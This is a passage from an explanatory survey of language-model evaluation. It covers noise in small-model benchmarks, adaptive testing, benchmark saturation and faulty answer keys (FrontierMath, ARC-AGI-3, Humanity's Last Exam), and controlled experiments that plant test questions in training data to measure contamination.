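| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the usual score was no better than chance for choosing between collections. Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. It did less well at predicting the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller models, reducing the error on 73% of benchmarks but raising it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD.

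Decision accuracy applies the same measure to the small and the large models, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a larger one. It does not measure whether the larger model will also solve more problems.

Other changes helped less. Averaging scores over several final checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised it on MMLU by 2.6 points, even though the test then had far fewer questions. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may point to poor questions, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so about seven would overlap by chance, which makes this weaker evidence than it seems. Dropping subjects also changes what the test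 covers, which matters if users care about the dropped subjects.

In 2024, Kydlíček and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used training runs to choose tasks for FineTasks, a benchmark suite for languages other than English. Scores on each task had to rise steadily during training, show little noise, exceed chance clearly and early, and rank models consistently.

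Developers of models for less widely tested languages have since used similar checks. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) applies them to Portuguese benchmarks, using checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, a model trained on 11.5 trillion tokens. On some benchmarks, the model beat the baseline by 5% only after training on between 755 billion and more than a trillion tokens, so a developer testing an idea on a short run would see no improvement on them. Only ENEM, BLUEX and OAB had both tolerable noise and a strong correlation between score and training step. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports a similar screening for Hindi, which led its developers to drop four tests, including IITP-MR, on which scores fell as training went on.

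Both these projects define the signal-to-noise ratio as the mean score divided by its standard deviation, which can be misleading on its own. A four-option test on which every checkpoint scores close to 25% has a high ratio by this definition, although it registers no improvement. Measuring the correlation between scores and training steps exposes this problem, as does the definition used by Heineman and colleagues, which is based on differences between models.

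### Choosing items to suit the checkpoint

Besides changing the score, evaluators can avoid floor effects by changing the questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* uses item response theory to give adaptive tests to models during pretraining. It estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the published results of 102 base models. The software starts every checkpoint on the same item, re-estimates the checkpoint's ability after each answer, and picks the remaining item that is most informative at that estimate. Items usually get easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one.

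The researchers tried this on six benchmarks and six pretraining runs, with 61 to 94 checkpoints from each run. They compared it with two simpler methods that use randomly chosen items, one scored by accuracy and the other by estimated ability. The table gives the averages for tests of 50 items.

| Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
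|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Variation from one checkpoint to the next (lower is better) | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Correlation of score with order of training (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Estimating ability accounts for most of the improvement in predicting ranks, and adaptive selection accounts for most of the drop in variation. The adaptive test's advantage in predicting ranks shrinks as tests get longer. With 500 items, its error was 8.3, compared with 9.1 for random items scored by accuracy, but its variation was still less than half as large.

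Adaptive selection also helped near the top of a benchmark's useful range. During the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's pretraining, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level. On an adaptive test of the same length, its estimated ability kept rising to the end, because HellaSwag's harder items still registered progress.

The method's difficulty estimates are limited by the 102 models used to make them. If none of those models solved an item, the software can only give it the maximum difficulty, so it cannot tell such items apart. A new model stronger than all of them would soon use up the other items. The researchers therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. Their third measure assumes that more training improves the ability being tested, which is reasonable over a whole training run but less safe over its last few steps.

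### The Olmo 3 suites

The developers of Olmo 3 combined several of these ideas in a set of 43 tasks. They began with the scores of models whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The largest model they trained from scratch for data experiments had 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The usual versions of the benchmarks were too hard to show improvement in models of that size. When scored in bits per byte, the same tasks showed progress even in models with 190 million parameters.

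The developers therefore built two suites. The Base Easy suite scores tasks in bits per byte and guides decisions on small models. The Base Main suite uses accuracy and pass@k, and is used for the final pretraining run and midtraining. The Easy suite let the developers experiment on models that couldn't solve the problems. To choose proportions for the training data, they trained many models of just 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula to predict bits per byte from the mixture.

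This procedure works only if the Easy and Main suites rank models similarly. The developers checked the rank correlation between the two and report that the rankings agree. This partly answers a question that the decision-accuracy figures of Heineman and colleagues left open.

They also removed noisy tests. They measured noise using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo 2 13B, and signal using ten base models from other developers trained with similar amounts of computation. They dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to swing between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. They kept CruxEval, which asks a model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, but left it out of the average because its noise would have obscured the results of the other coding tests.

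Some floor effects remained in the Main suite. On 180 LeetCode programming problems, seven of the twelve larger base models in the comparison scored 2% or less, including Llama 3.1 70B at 0.2%.

A developer who uses the same tests to make hundreds of decisions may end up with a model that suits those tests in particular. To check for this, the Olmo 3 developers did not use four of their benchmarks until the model was finished. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same precaution and found that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones. The Olmo 3 results mostly fit this pattern. Between OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, the average on the development coding tests rose from 10.4% to 30.7%, and the score on the held-out coding test rose from 3.1% to 17.1%. In mathematics, the development average rose from 41.7% to 54.7% and the held-out score from 16.2% to 23.7%.

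Comparisons between models from different developers were less consistent. Gaperon 8B averaged only 16.9% on the development mathematics tests but beat Olmo 3 7B on the held-out mathematics test, by 34.1% to 23.7%. It is hard to know which result to trust because each ability had only one held-out test.

### Predicting performance after post-training

Developers want a good base model mainly because they expect it to become a good assistant or agent. Researchers have tested this expectation mostly with small models and on mathematics, and the best evidence concerns pass@k rather than bits per byte.

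*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning applied to successive checkpoints of a pretraining run. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before this training generally had higher pass@k afterwards. The Olmo 3 developers set k to 16 because their reinforcement learning compares 16 attempts at each problem, and they observed that pass@16 acted as an upper limit on the improvement. This limit arises because the training has no success to reward if all 16 attempts fail.

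Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) sampled two base models with about 1.5 billion parameters, in most cases 256 times per problem, and concentrated on problems that the models solved on fewer than about 10% of attempts. Separate reinforcement learning runs tended to improve performance on the same problems. But the improvements of models that had already gone through post-training predicted these gains better than anything measured beforehand, including the base model's pass rate and the probability it gave to a correct solution, which is close to what bits per byte measures.

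Some of the improvement also came from learning the answer format. One of the base models often stopped without giving a final answer in the required form, and reinforcement learning corrected this. The model tended to gain more on problems where it had failed in this way more often, with a modest correlation of 0.26. A low base score on such a problem partly reflects the model's unfamiliarity with the task, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU.

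Scores taken midway through post-training can also be misleading. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) examines models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. A high score after the first stage did not reliably lead to a high score after the second. In one set of experiments, Qwen3 models trained on different collections of examples finished with very similar results.

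There is little evidence from outside mathematics. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes scoring a base model on how well it distinguishes better responses from worse ones. The researchers then trained three models with reinforcement learning on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and the models' final ranking matched their ranking by score. A model with 4 billion parameters finished ahead of one with 7 billion, as the score had predicted, so size alone does not explain the result. But three models can finish in only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match one time in six. The result is therefore weak support for the researchers' description of the score as a faithful predictor.

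## How quickly benchmarks reach their ceilings

Small base models often score near the floor, while the leading companies' finished assistants more often reach the ceiling. Some benchmarks that every model failed almost completely in 2025 are now too easy for the best models. Evidence on how fast this happens comes from one broad survey of benchmarks and from the records of individual tests since their launch.

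### A survey of sixty benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* covers 60 text-based benchmarks. The researchers drew candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 model reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Benchmarks from the reports had to appear in at least five of them. The researchers then added types of benchmarks that were scarce, such as multilingual ones. The benchmarks ranged in age from one month to nine and a half years.

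They measured how tightly the best models cluster on each benchmark:

1. Take the scores of the five best models.
2. Subtract the fifth score from the first.
3. Divide this gap by its standard error to get R.
4. Calculate the saturation index, exp(−R²).

If all five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to chance variation. The researchers divide the scale into five bands, and the last column of the table gives each band in standard errors.

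| Saturation | Index | Gap between first and fifth model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.3 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | over 2.1 |

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 fell into the top two saturation bands, including 14 in the highest. A gap of 1.96 standard errors between the best and fifth-best models, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives an index of only 0.02, so even a benchmark with "low" saturation may fail to separate the two.

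### Saturation and stagnation

On a saturated benchmark, the best models are statistically tied near the highest score the benchmark allows. When scores bunch together well below that level, the researchers call it stagnation. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. The conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example. Faults in the test can also cause stagnation, such as the checks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that reject correct solutions.

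The index measures only whether the best models are tied. A benchmark's true ceiling is usually unknown, so the researchers use the best score so far instead, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. Five models with scores from 93% to 95% get the same index as five with scores from 5% to 7%, although the first five may have mastered the task and the others can hardly do it. The researchers acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low, so their 29 benchmarks may include some that are too hard for current models.

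### How many items to count

The researchers calculate the standard error from the square root of the number of items rather than the number itself, so a 500-item test counts as about 22 items. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If they used the actual number of items, the largest benchmarks would almost never count as saturated, because their standard errors would be so small.

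This choice greatly affects the index. Suppose the best model on a 500-item test scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. With 22 effective items, the standard error of the gap is 7.1 points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.92 (very high). With all 500 items, the standard error is 1.5 points, R is 1.33 and the index is 0.17 (low). The table repeats the calculation for larger tests with the same two scores.

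| Items in the test | Index with the square root | Index with the full number |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.17 (low) |
| 5,000 | 0.78 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| 50,000 | 0.45 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |

The researchers also tried the full number. The order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same band. A larger effective sample always lowers the index, so the count of 29 could only have shrunk.

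One argument for the smaller number is that leaderboards differ in their prompts and grading, which the ordinary standard error doesn't account for. But the size of this extra error isn't tied to the square root of the number of items. The survey is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

The choice also affects one of the main findings, that larger test sets tend to have lower saturation. In the table, saturation falls from very high to moderate as the test grows, even though the models' scores stay the same, so part of the link comes from how the index is calculated. The researchers' advice to write larger tests is still reasonable, as long as the extra items are hard enough to separate the best models.

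### Age and secrecy

Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend is not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says that saturation rates increase with age. In a regression that considered many properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects.

A snapshot of many benchmarks is a weak way to study how benchmarks age, because it does not follow any of them over time. Developers may stop reporting a test that no longer separates their models, which would make tests that saturated long ago less likely to enter the sample. The researchers also warn that many leaderboards omit the newest models. Either problem could hide an effect of age. The figure for young benchmarks is more informative, since more than four in ten were highly saturated within two years.

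The slides list private test sets among the "myths" about what prevents saturation. This conclusion rests on 4 private benchmarks and 56 public ones. If private benchmarks had the same 48% chance of high saturation as the whole sample, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the four was highly saturated. Even that result would therefore not have been convincing evidence that private test sets prevent saturation, and a comparison of index values could have detected only a large difference. A test that never leaks will still saturate once models learn to solve its problems.

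Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and the researchers name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as tests that had lasted. The ARC-AGI example is already out of date. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version.

### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

The research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics tests no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its original, unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025. Its 50 problems came mostly from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on research and condensed the result into a question that software can mark.

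The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). All the models together had solved three problems, and their solutions relied on assumptions they had not justified. Epoch warned on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose slowly at first. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 non-public problems (31%) in January 2026, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the spring. Epoch then corrected the test, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest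 problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version in June. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two of them are public, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says its scores normally cover only the other 41. A score of 97.6% therefore means 40 of 41 problems solved. Astra also solved the one problem no earlier model had solved, after which Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

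Epoch's judgement is based on the fact that at least one model has now solved each problem, and that a model better than Astra could solve only one more. It does not depend on whether the top models are tied. The test may still separate Astra from weaker models, but it is little help in comparing the best ones. 量子位 puts Fable 5 at 90.2%, three problems behind Astra. If the two models were equally good and their results differed on only three problems, one model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

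OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, so its models may have had an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the difference is not statistically significant and comes from a single model, so it does not rule out an advantage for later ones.

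### Wrong answers and false ceilings

Repairs to the test explain part of the jump from 38% to 88%. While testing its models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for doubtful problems, which mathematicians checked one by one. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them. Earlier human reviews had estimated that about one in 20 problems had errors, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency.

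Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. If the original test marked correct solutions to all 19 as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems, so the ceiling there could have been as low as 57%.

These ceilings change how to read the earlier scores. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original Tiers 1–3. If it got no credit for the faulty problems, it had solved about 87% of the sound ones. On the same assumption, its 38% on Tier 4 would become about 60%. The real figures were probably lower, because some corrections may not have changed the answer, and a model may sometimes have matched a faulty answer key. According to Digital Applied, the corrections raised all models' scores but left the rankings broadly intact.

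Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also look like a limit on what AI can do. In October 2025, Epoch published an analysis headlined "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had by then solved 57% of the problems at least once. In 2026, Epoch left 58% of the problems unchanged. These figures may be close partly by coincidence, since models can solve a problem that has a minor error. But at least some of the problems that seemed out of reach probably had wrong answers in the key.

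Very hard tests are prone to wrong answer keys because of how their creators select questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert questions released in January 2025, rejected submissions that leading models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily. If 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 90% of the other 95, the filter keeps 9 or 10 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones. About a third of the questions in the finished test would then have wrong keys.

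FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and published the result as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025). At that rate, a scientist who answered every one of those questions correctly would score about 70%. The estimate does not cover the exam's other subjects, of which mathematics is the largest, so it does not give a ceiling for the whole exam.

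When Humanity's Last Exam launched, the best models scored below 10%. Later scores are harder to interpret than FrontierMath's. As noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out, GPT-6 Astra ranks last on the exam among the models compared in OpenAI's own September 2026 tables, despite scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Astra may be weaker at what the exam covers. But if the leading models are all close to a ceiling lowered by wrong answers in the exam's key, their ranking would mean little.

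### Starting near the floor

Creators of new benchmarks make them hard enough that models initially score near the floor, so that the benchmarks take longer to saturate. Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated sooner than mathematicians had expected. In 2024, Terence Tao thought that the hardest of the original FrontierMath problems might hold out for several more years. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that in the spring of 2026, the FrontierMath team still expected the benchmark to take another year or two to saturate. Tier 4 reached that point within months.

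When scores are near the floor, a test needs many problems to rank models, but problems that take experts weeks to solve are too expensive to produce by the thousand. GPT-5 Pro's record score of 13% was one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's, a difference Epoch AI described as not statistically significant. Epoch's staff had to run the problems through the web apps and grade the answers by hand, because developers had not yet made the models available through an API.

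A benchmark may stay informative for only a short time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version in June. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but Anthropic's models moved through most of the test's range in about half a year.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, have risen at a similar pace. People can solve all of the puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best model at the March launch scored 0.50%. The foundation verified a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) it reports 62.7% for Astra in September.

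Whether ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* relies on the higher figure to claim that the model saturates the benchmark. The standard figure is better for comparing developers' models, and it leaves plenty of room for improvement. The higher figure shows that this room may disappear as soon as other developers' models have similar software.

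In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham argues that the familiar recipe for reasoning tests is obsolete. That recipe called for text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. He cites GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed useful for a long time but is now saturated. Burnham proposes giving up one part of the recipe, such as the requirement that human experts can do the tasks. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete as saturated too.

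Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) take this approach in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 conjectures that were still unproven in August 2026, from a list of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

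This design needs no answer key, so it avoids the kind of error that affected FrontierMath, but a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could still make a problem easier or impossible. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* says that 50 of the translations come from an existing Google project and that AI produced the other 18, which have passed an initial review. As with other benchmarks that launch near the floor, small leads are hard to interpret. A lead of two problems over a model that solved none would not be statistically significant, even though a full run can cost up to $20,400 per model.

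### When saturation is good news

High scores on a saturated test may simply mean that models have learnt to do the task. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI researchers tested a model on school arithmetic about five years ago and were delighted when it scored 55%, close to the 60% scored by a group of children aged 9 to 12. By 2023, the company's best model passed the same test easily, and the researchers moved on to harder exams. The rise in scores reflected real progress, even though the test could no longer rank the best models.

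*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* accepts this reading when a benchmark is well designed and measures a clearly defined ability, but many benchmarks do not meet that condition. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented quality problems, including wrong labels, ambiguous questions and signs of contamination. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, raise a similar doubt about reasoning tests because many of the datasets have probably entered training data.

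A test may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ-accuracy is meant to measure social bias, but its ranking of models was closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Reaching its ceiling might therefore show that a model reasons well, but the model could still be biased.

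A sound test remains useful for some decisions after it has saturated. A company that needs reliable arithmetic has little reason to prefer a model that scores 99% over one that scores 98%. But it would want to know if the next version of its chosen model scored 90%, and the old test would show that drop clearly.

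## Experiments that put test questions into training data

Researchers cannot tell from a finished model's score how much of it comes from leaked questions. Comparing the model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions does not isolate the effect of leakage. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that the two groups may also differ in difficulty, format and popularity. For example, a famous easy question is more likely than an obscure hard one to appear in training text, and models would answer it correctly more often even without leakage. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which test questions to add to the training data.

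### How the experiments work

The simplest design has four steps:

1. Divide a benchmark's items into groups at random.
2. Insert one group into the training text a known number of times, and keep another group out.
3. Train a model on this text.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the planted and held-out items.

Experimenters choose at random which test questions to put into the training data, so the difference in accuracy between those questions and the rest measures the effect of the leak. Another design, which takes more compute, uses a separate model for each amount of leaked data, including one model trained with none, and tests them all on the whole benchmark.

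Comparing one model's scores on planted and held-out questions is misleading if the planted questions help it answer the held-out ones. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found near-duplicate questions in all seven benchmarks they used, and sometimes the text of one question gave away the answer to another. After they filtered the questions heavily, a model that scored over 97% on planted questions scored 42.2% on held-out ones. A model trained without the planted questions scored 41.9% on the same held-out set, so the planted questions had given almost no help.

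Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz ran an early experiment of this kind on small models in 2022. They distinguished memorisation, where the model stores a test item, from exploitation, where the stored item changes the model's answer. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), they showed that a model can memorise test items without exploiting them. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used rephrased test questions as training data instead of exact copies. Bordt and colleagues report that this raised the score of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters by more than 20 percentage points.

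### Multiple-choice questions in pretraining

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered multiple-choice questions through the training text, each repeated 4 to 144 times, and kept 10,000 other questions out. The table gives results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, according to the 2022 "Chinchilla" research.

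| Parameters | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions raised the 774-million-parameter model's score from 49.2% to 64.8%. In the earlier formula for leaks, q was about 0.31, so the model correctly answered nearly a third of the questions it would otherwise have failed. Yet one copy of 10,000 questions takes up only about half a million tokens, or 0.003% of this model's training text.

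The researchers estimate that a single copy could add up to 3 points. They did not measure this properly because preliminary runs with one copy usually gave differences of one or two points, within their margin of error.

Leaked test questions raised scores more in larger models and less in models trained on more text. When all the models were trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the questions added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. For the smallest model, twelve copies added 18 points when it was trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the compute-optimal amount.

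### How later training erases a leak

A longer training run makes the planted questions a smaller share of the text and also gives the model more time to forget them. To measure the forgetting directly, Bordt and colleagues planted all the questions in one early stretch of a long run of the 124-million-parameter model, then tracked their effect as training continued on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for this model, the planted questions still raised accuracy, regardless of how many times the model had seen them. After five times that amount, they no longer raised accuracy, even if the model had seen them 144 times.

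This required fresh text. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank at first but then levelled off above zero.

They repeated the test on partly trained versions of two larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, adding every question from four benchmarks to the training data four times. OLMo-7B's accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of its remaining training, it had lost 87% of that gain. Its scores were back to normal on two of the benchmarks but still about 2 points too high on the other two, HellaSwag and PIQA. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B and needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget to the same degree.

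Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. After many steps, the share of an early update that remains in the parameters is

remaining share = product over later steps of (1 − learning rate × weight decay)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of what earlier steps contributed. About 5% of a contribution remains after 100,000 steps and 0.25% after 200,000.

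Because models in the experiments forgot faster than this formula predicts, the researchers use it as a conservative estimate of forgetting in training runs they could not afford to repeat. They conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the text from the first 40% of its training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the text from the first 10%. The argument is indirect, since early text also shapes what a model learns later. For Llama 3 405B, they also had to assume the weight decay setting. Even if they are right, that model may not have forgotten test questions that appeared in the other 90% of its training.

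Unexpectedly, questions spread evenly through the training run had a larger effect than those seen mostly near the end. Questions seen mostly at the start had the least effect, as one would expect. This result is less reassuring for popular benchmarks, whose copies probably sit on many web pages. If a developer shuffles those pages, the same questions recur throughout training.

Forgetting here also means only that accuracy on the planted questions no longer differs from accuracy on the others, so some trace of them may remain. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* that Duan and colleagues (2025) described sequences that a model seemed to have lost by the end of training but that later resurfaced.

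### Problems that need a written solution

A small shift in probability can be enough for a model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, because it only has to rate the right option above a few others. Writing out a solution is harder, since one wrong token can make the model depart from the solution it memorised. Schaeffer and colleagues studied written solutions using the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. They trained separate models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test.

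They first had to repair the scoring software. A widely used program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct.

Models trained on up to about 10 copies of the test questions solved hardly more problems than models trained without them. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to the ceiling. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text, which is far more than an accidental leak would add.

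The models' loss on the reference solutions (their error in predicting the text) told a different story. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss at each dose:

loss = E + A × compute^(−α)

As computation grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E is the estimated lowest loss that any amount of computation could reach. For clean text, E was 3.59. Almost every contaminated model had a lower loss, even with a single copy of the test. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.03.

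The researchers conclude that one copy of the test questions can lower the loss more than an infinite amount of computation. This conclusion depends heavily on extrapolating from five small models. A loss of 3.59 means that the model gives each correct token a probability of under 3% on average, and it is hard to believe that unlimited computation would do no better on school mathematics. The safer conclusion is that a single copy measurably lowers the loss long before it affects the number of problems solved. As in the dispute over emergent abilities, an all-or-nothing score hid a steady change, but here the change was memorisation.

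The researchers tested whether the models had learnt any mathematics from the leak by changing the wording of the problems in one test and the numbers in another. Accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04% at every dose they report, which shows that the high scores came from recall. The models may still have gained a little real skill, because clean models also scored about 0% on the altered problems, and this floor effect would have hidden a small improvement.

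Recall of long solutions was also fragile. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable ones more often. If a model that has memorised a solution picks the right next token 99% of the time at a temperature above 0, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time, but a 400-token solution only about 2% of the time.

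In the largest model, trained on data containing 316 copies of the test questions, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400. Accuracy fell by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on many copies, compared with about 2 in models trained on few. Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for contamination. That seems premature for larger models, because the models trained without the test questions could solve almost nothing. The experiment therefore cannot show how much accuracy a model that can do the mathematics would lose at the same temperature.

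Further training could also remove the advantage. The researchers fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate set of official training problems. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, the loss usually fell. The heavily contaminated models were therefore improving on new problems while forgetting the old ones, and a developer who looked only at the original test would have concluded that fine-tuning had made them worse.

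### Leaks during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning comes late in training and uses little data, so leaked test questions make up a larger share of that data and are less likely to be forgotten through further training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a direct comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Fine-tuning data | Average on six benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math |
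|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% | 34.0% |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks | 53.3% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% | 37.5% |

The leak added 10.8 points with fewer than 4,000 extra examples, which is more than half of the improvement from 1.2 million clean ones. On Minerva Math, the contaminated model scored higher than the model trained on far more clean data. The leak did not help on AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, where the contaminated model and the first clean one both scored 77.5%.

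A model might do better on test questions planted in its training data because it memorised the answers or because the questions taught it something useful. Singh ruled out the second explanation by writing 2,048 tasks that a model can only guess at unless it has seen the answers. Each task shows a programming problem with four possible values and an arbitrary code, and only a private list records which value goes with which code.

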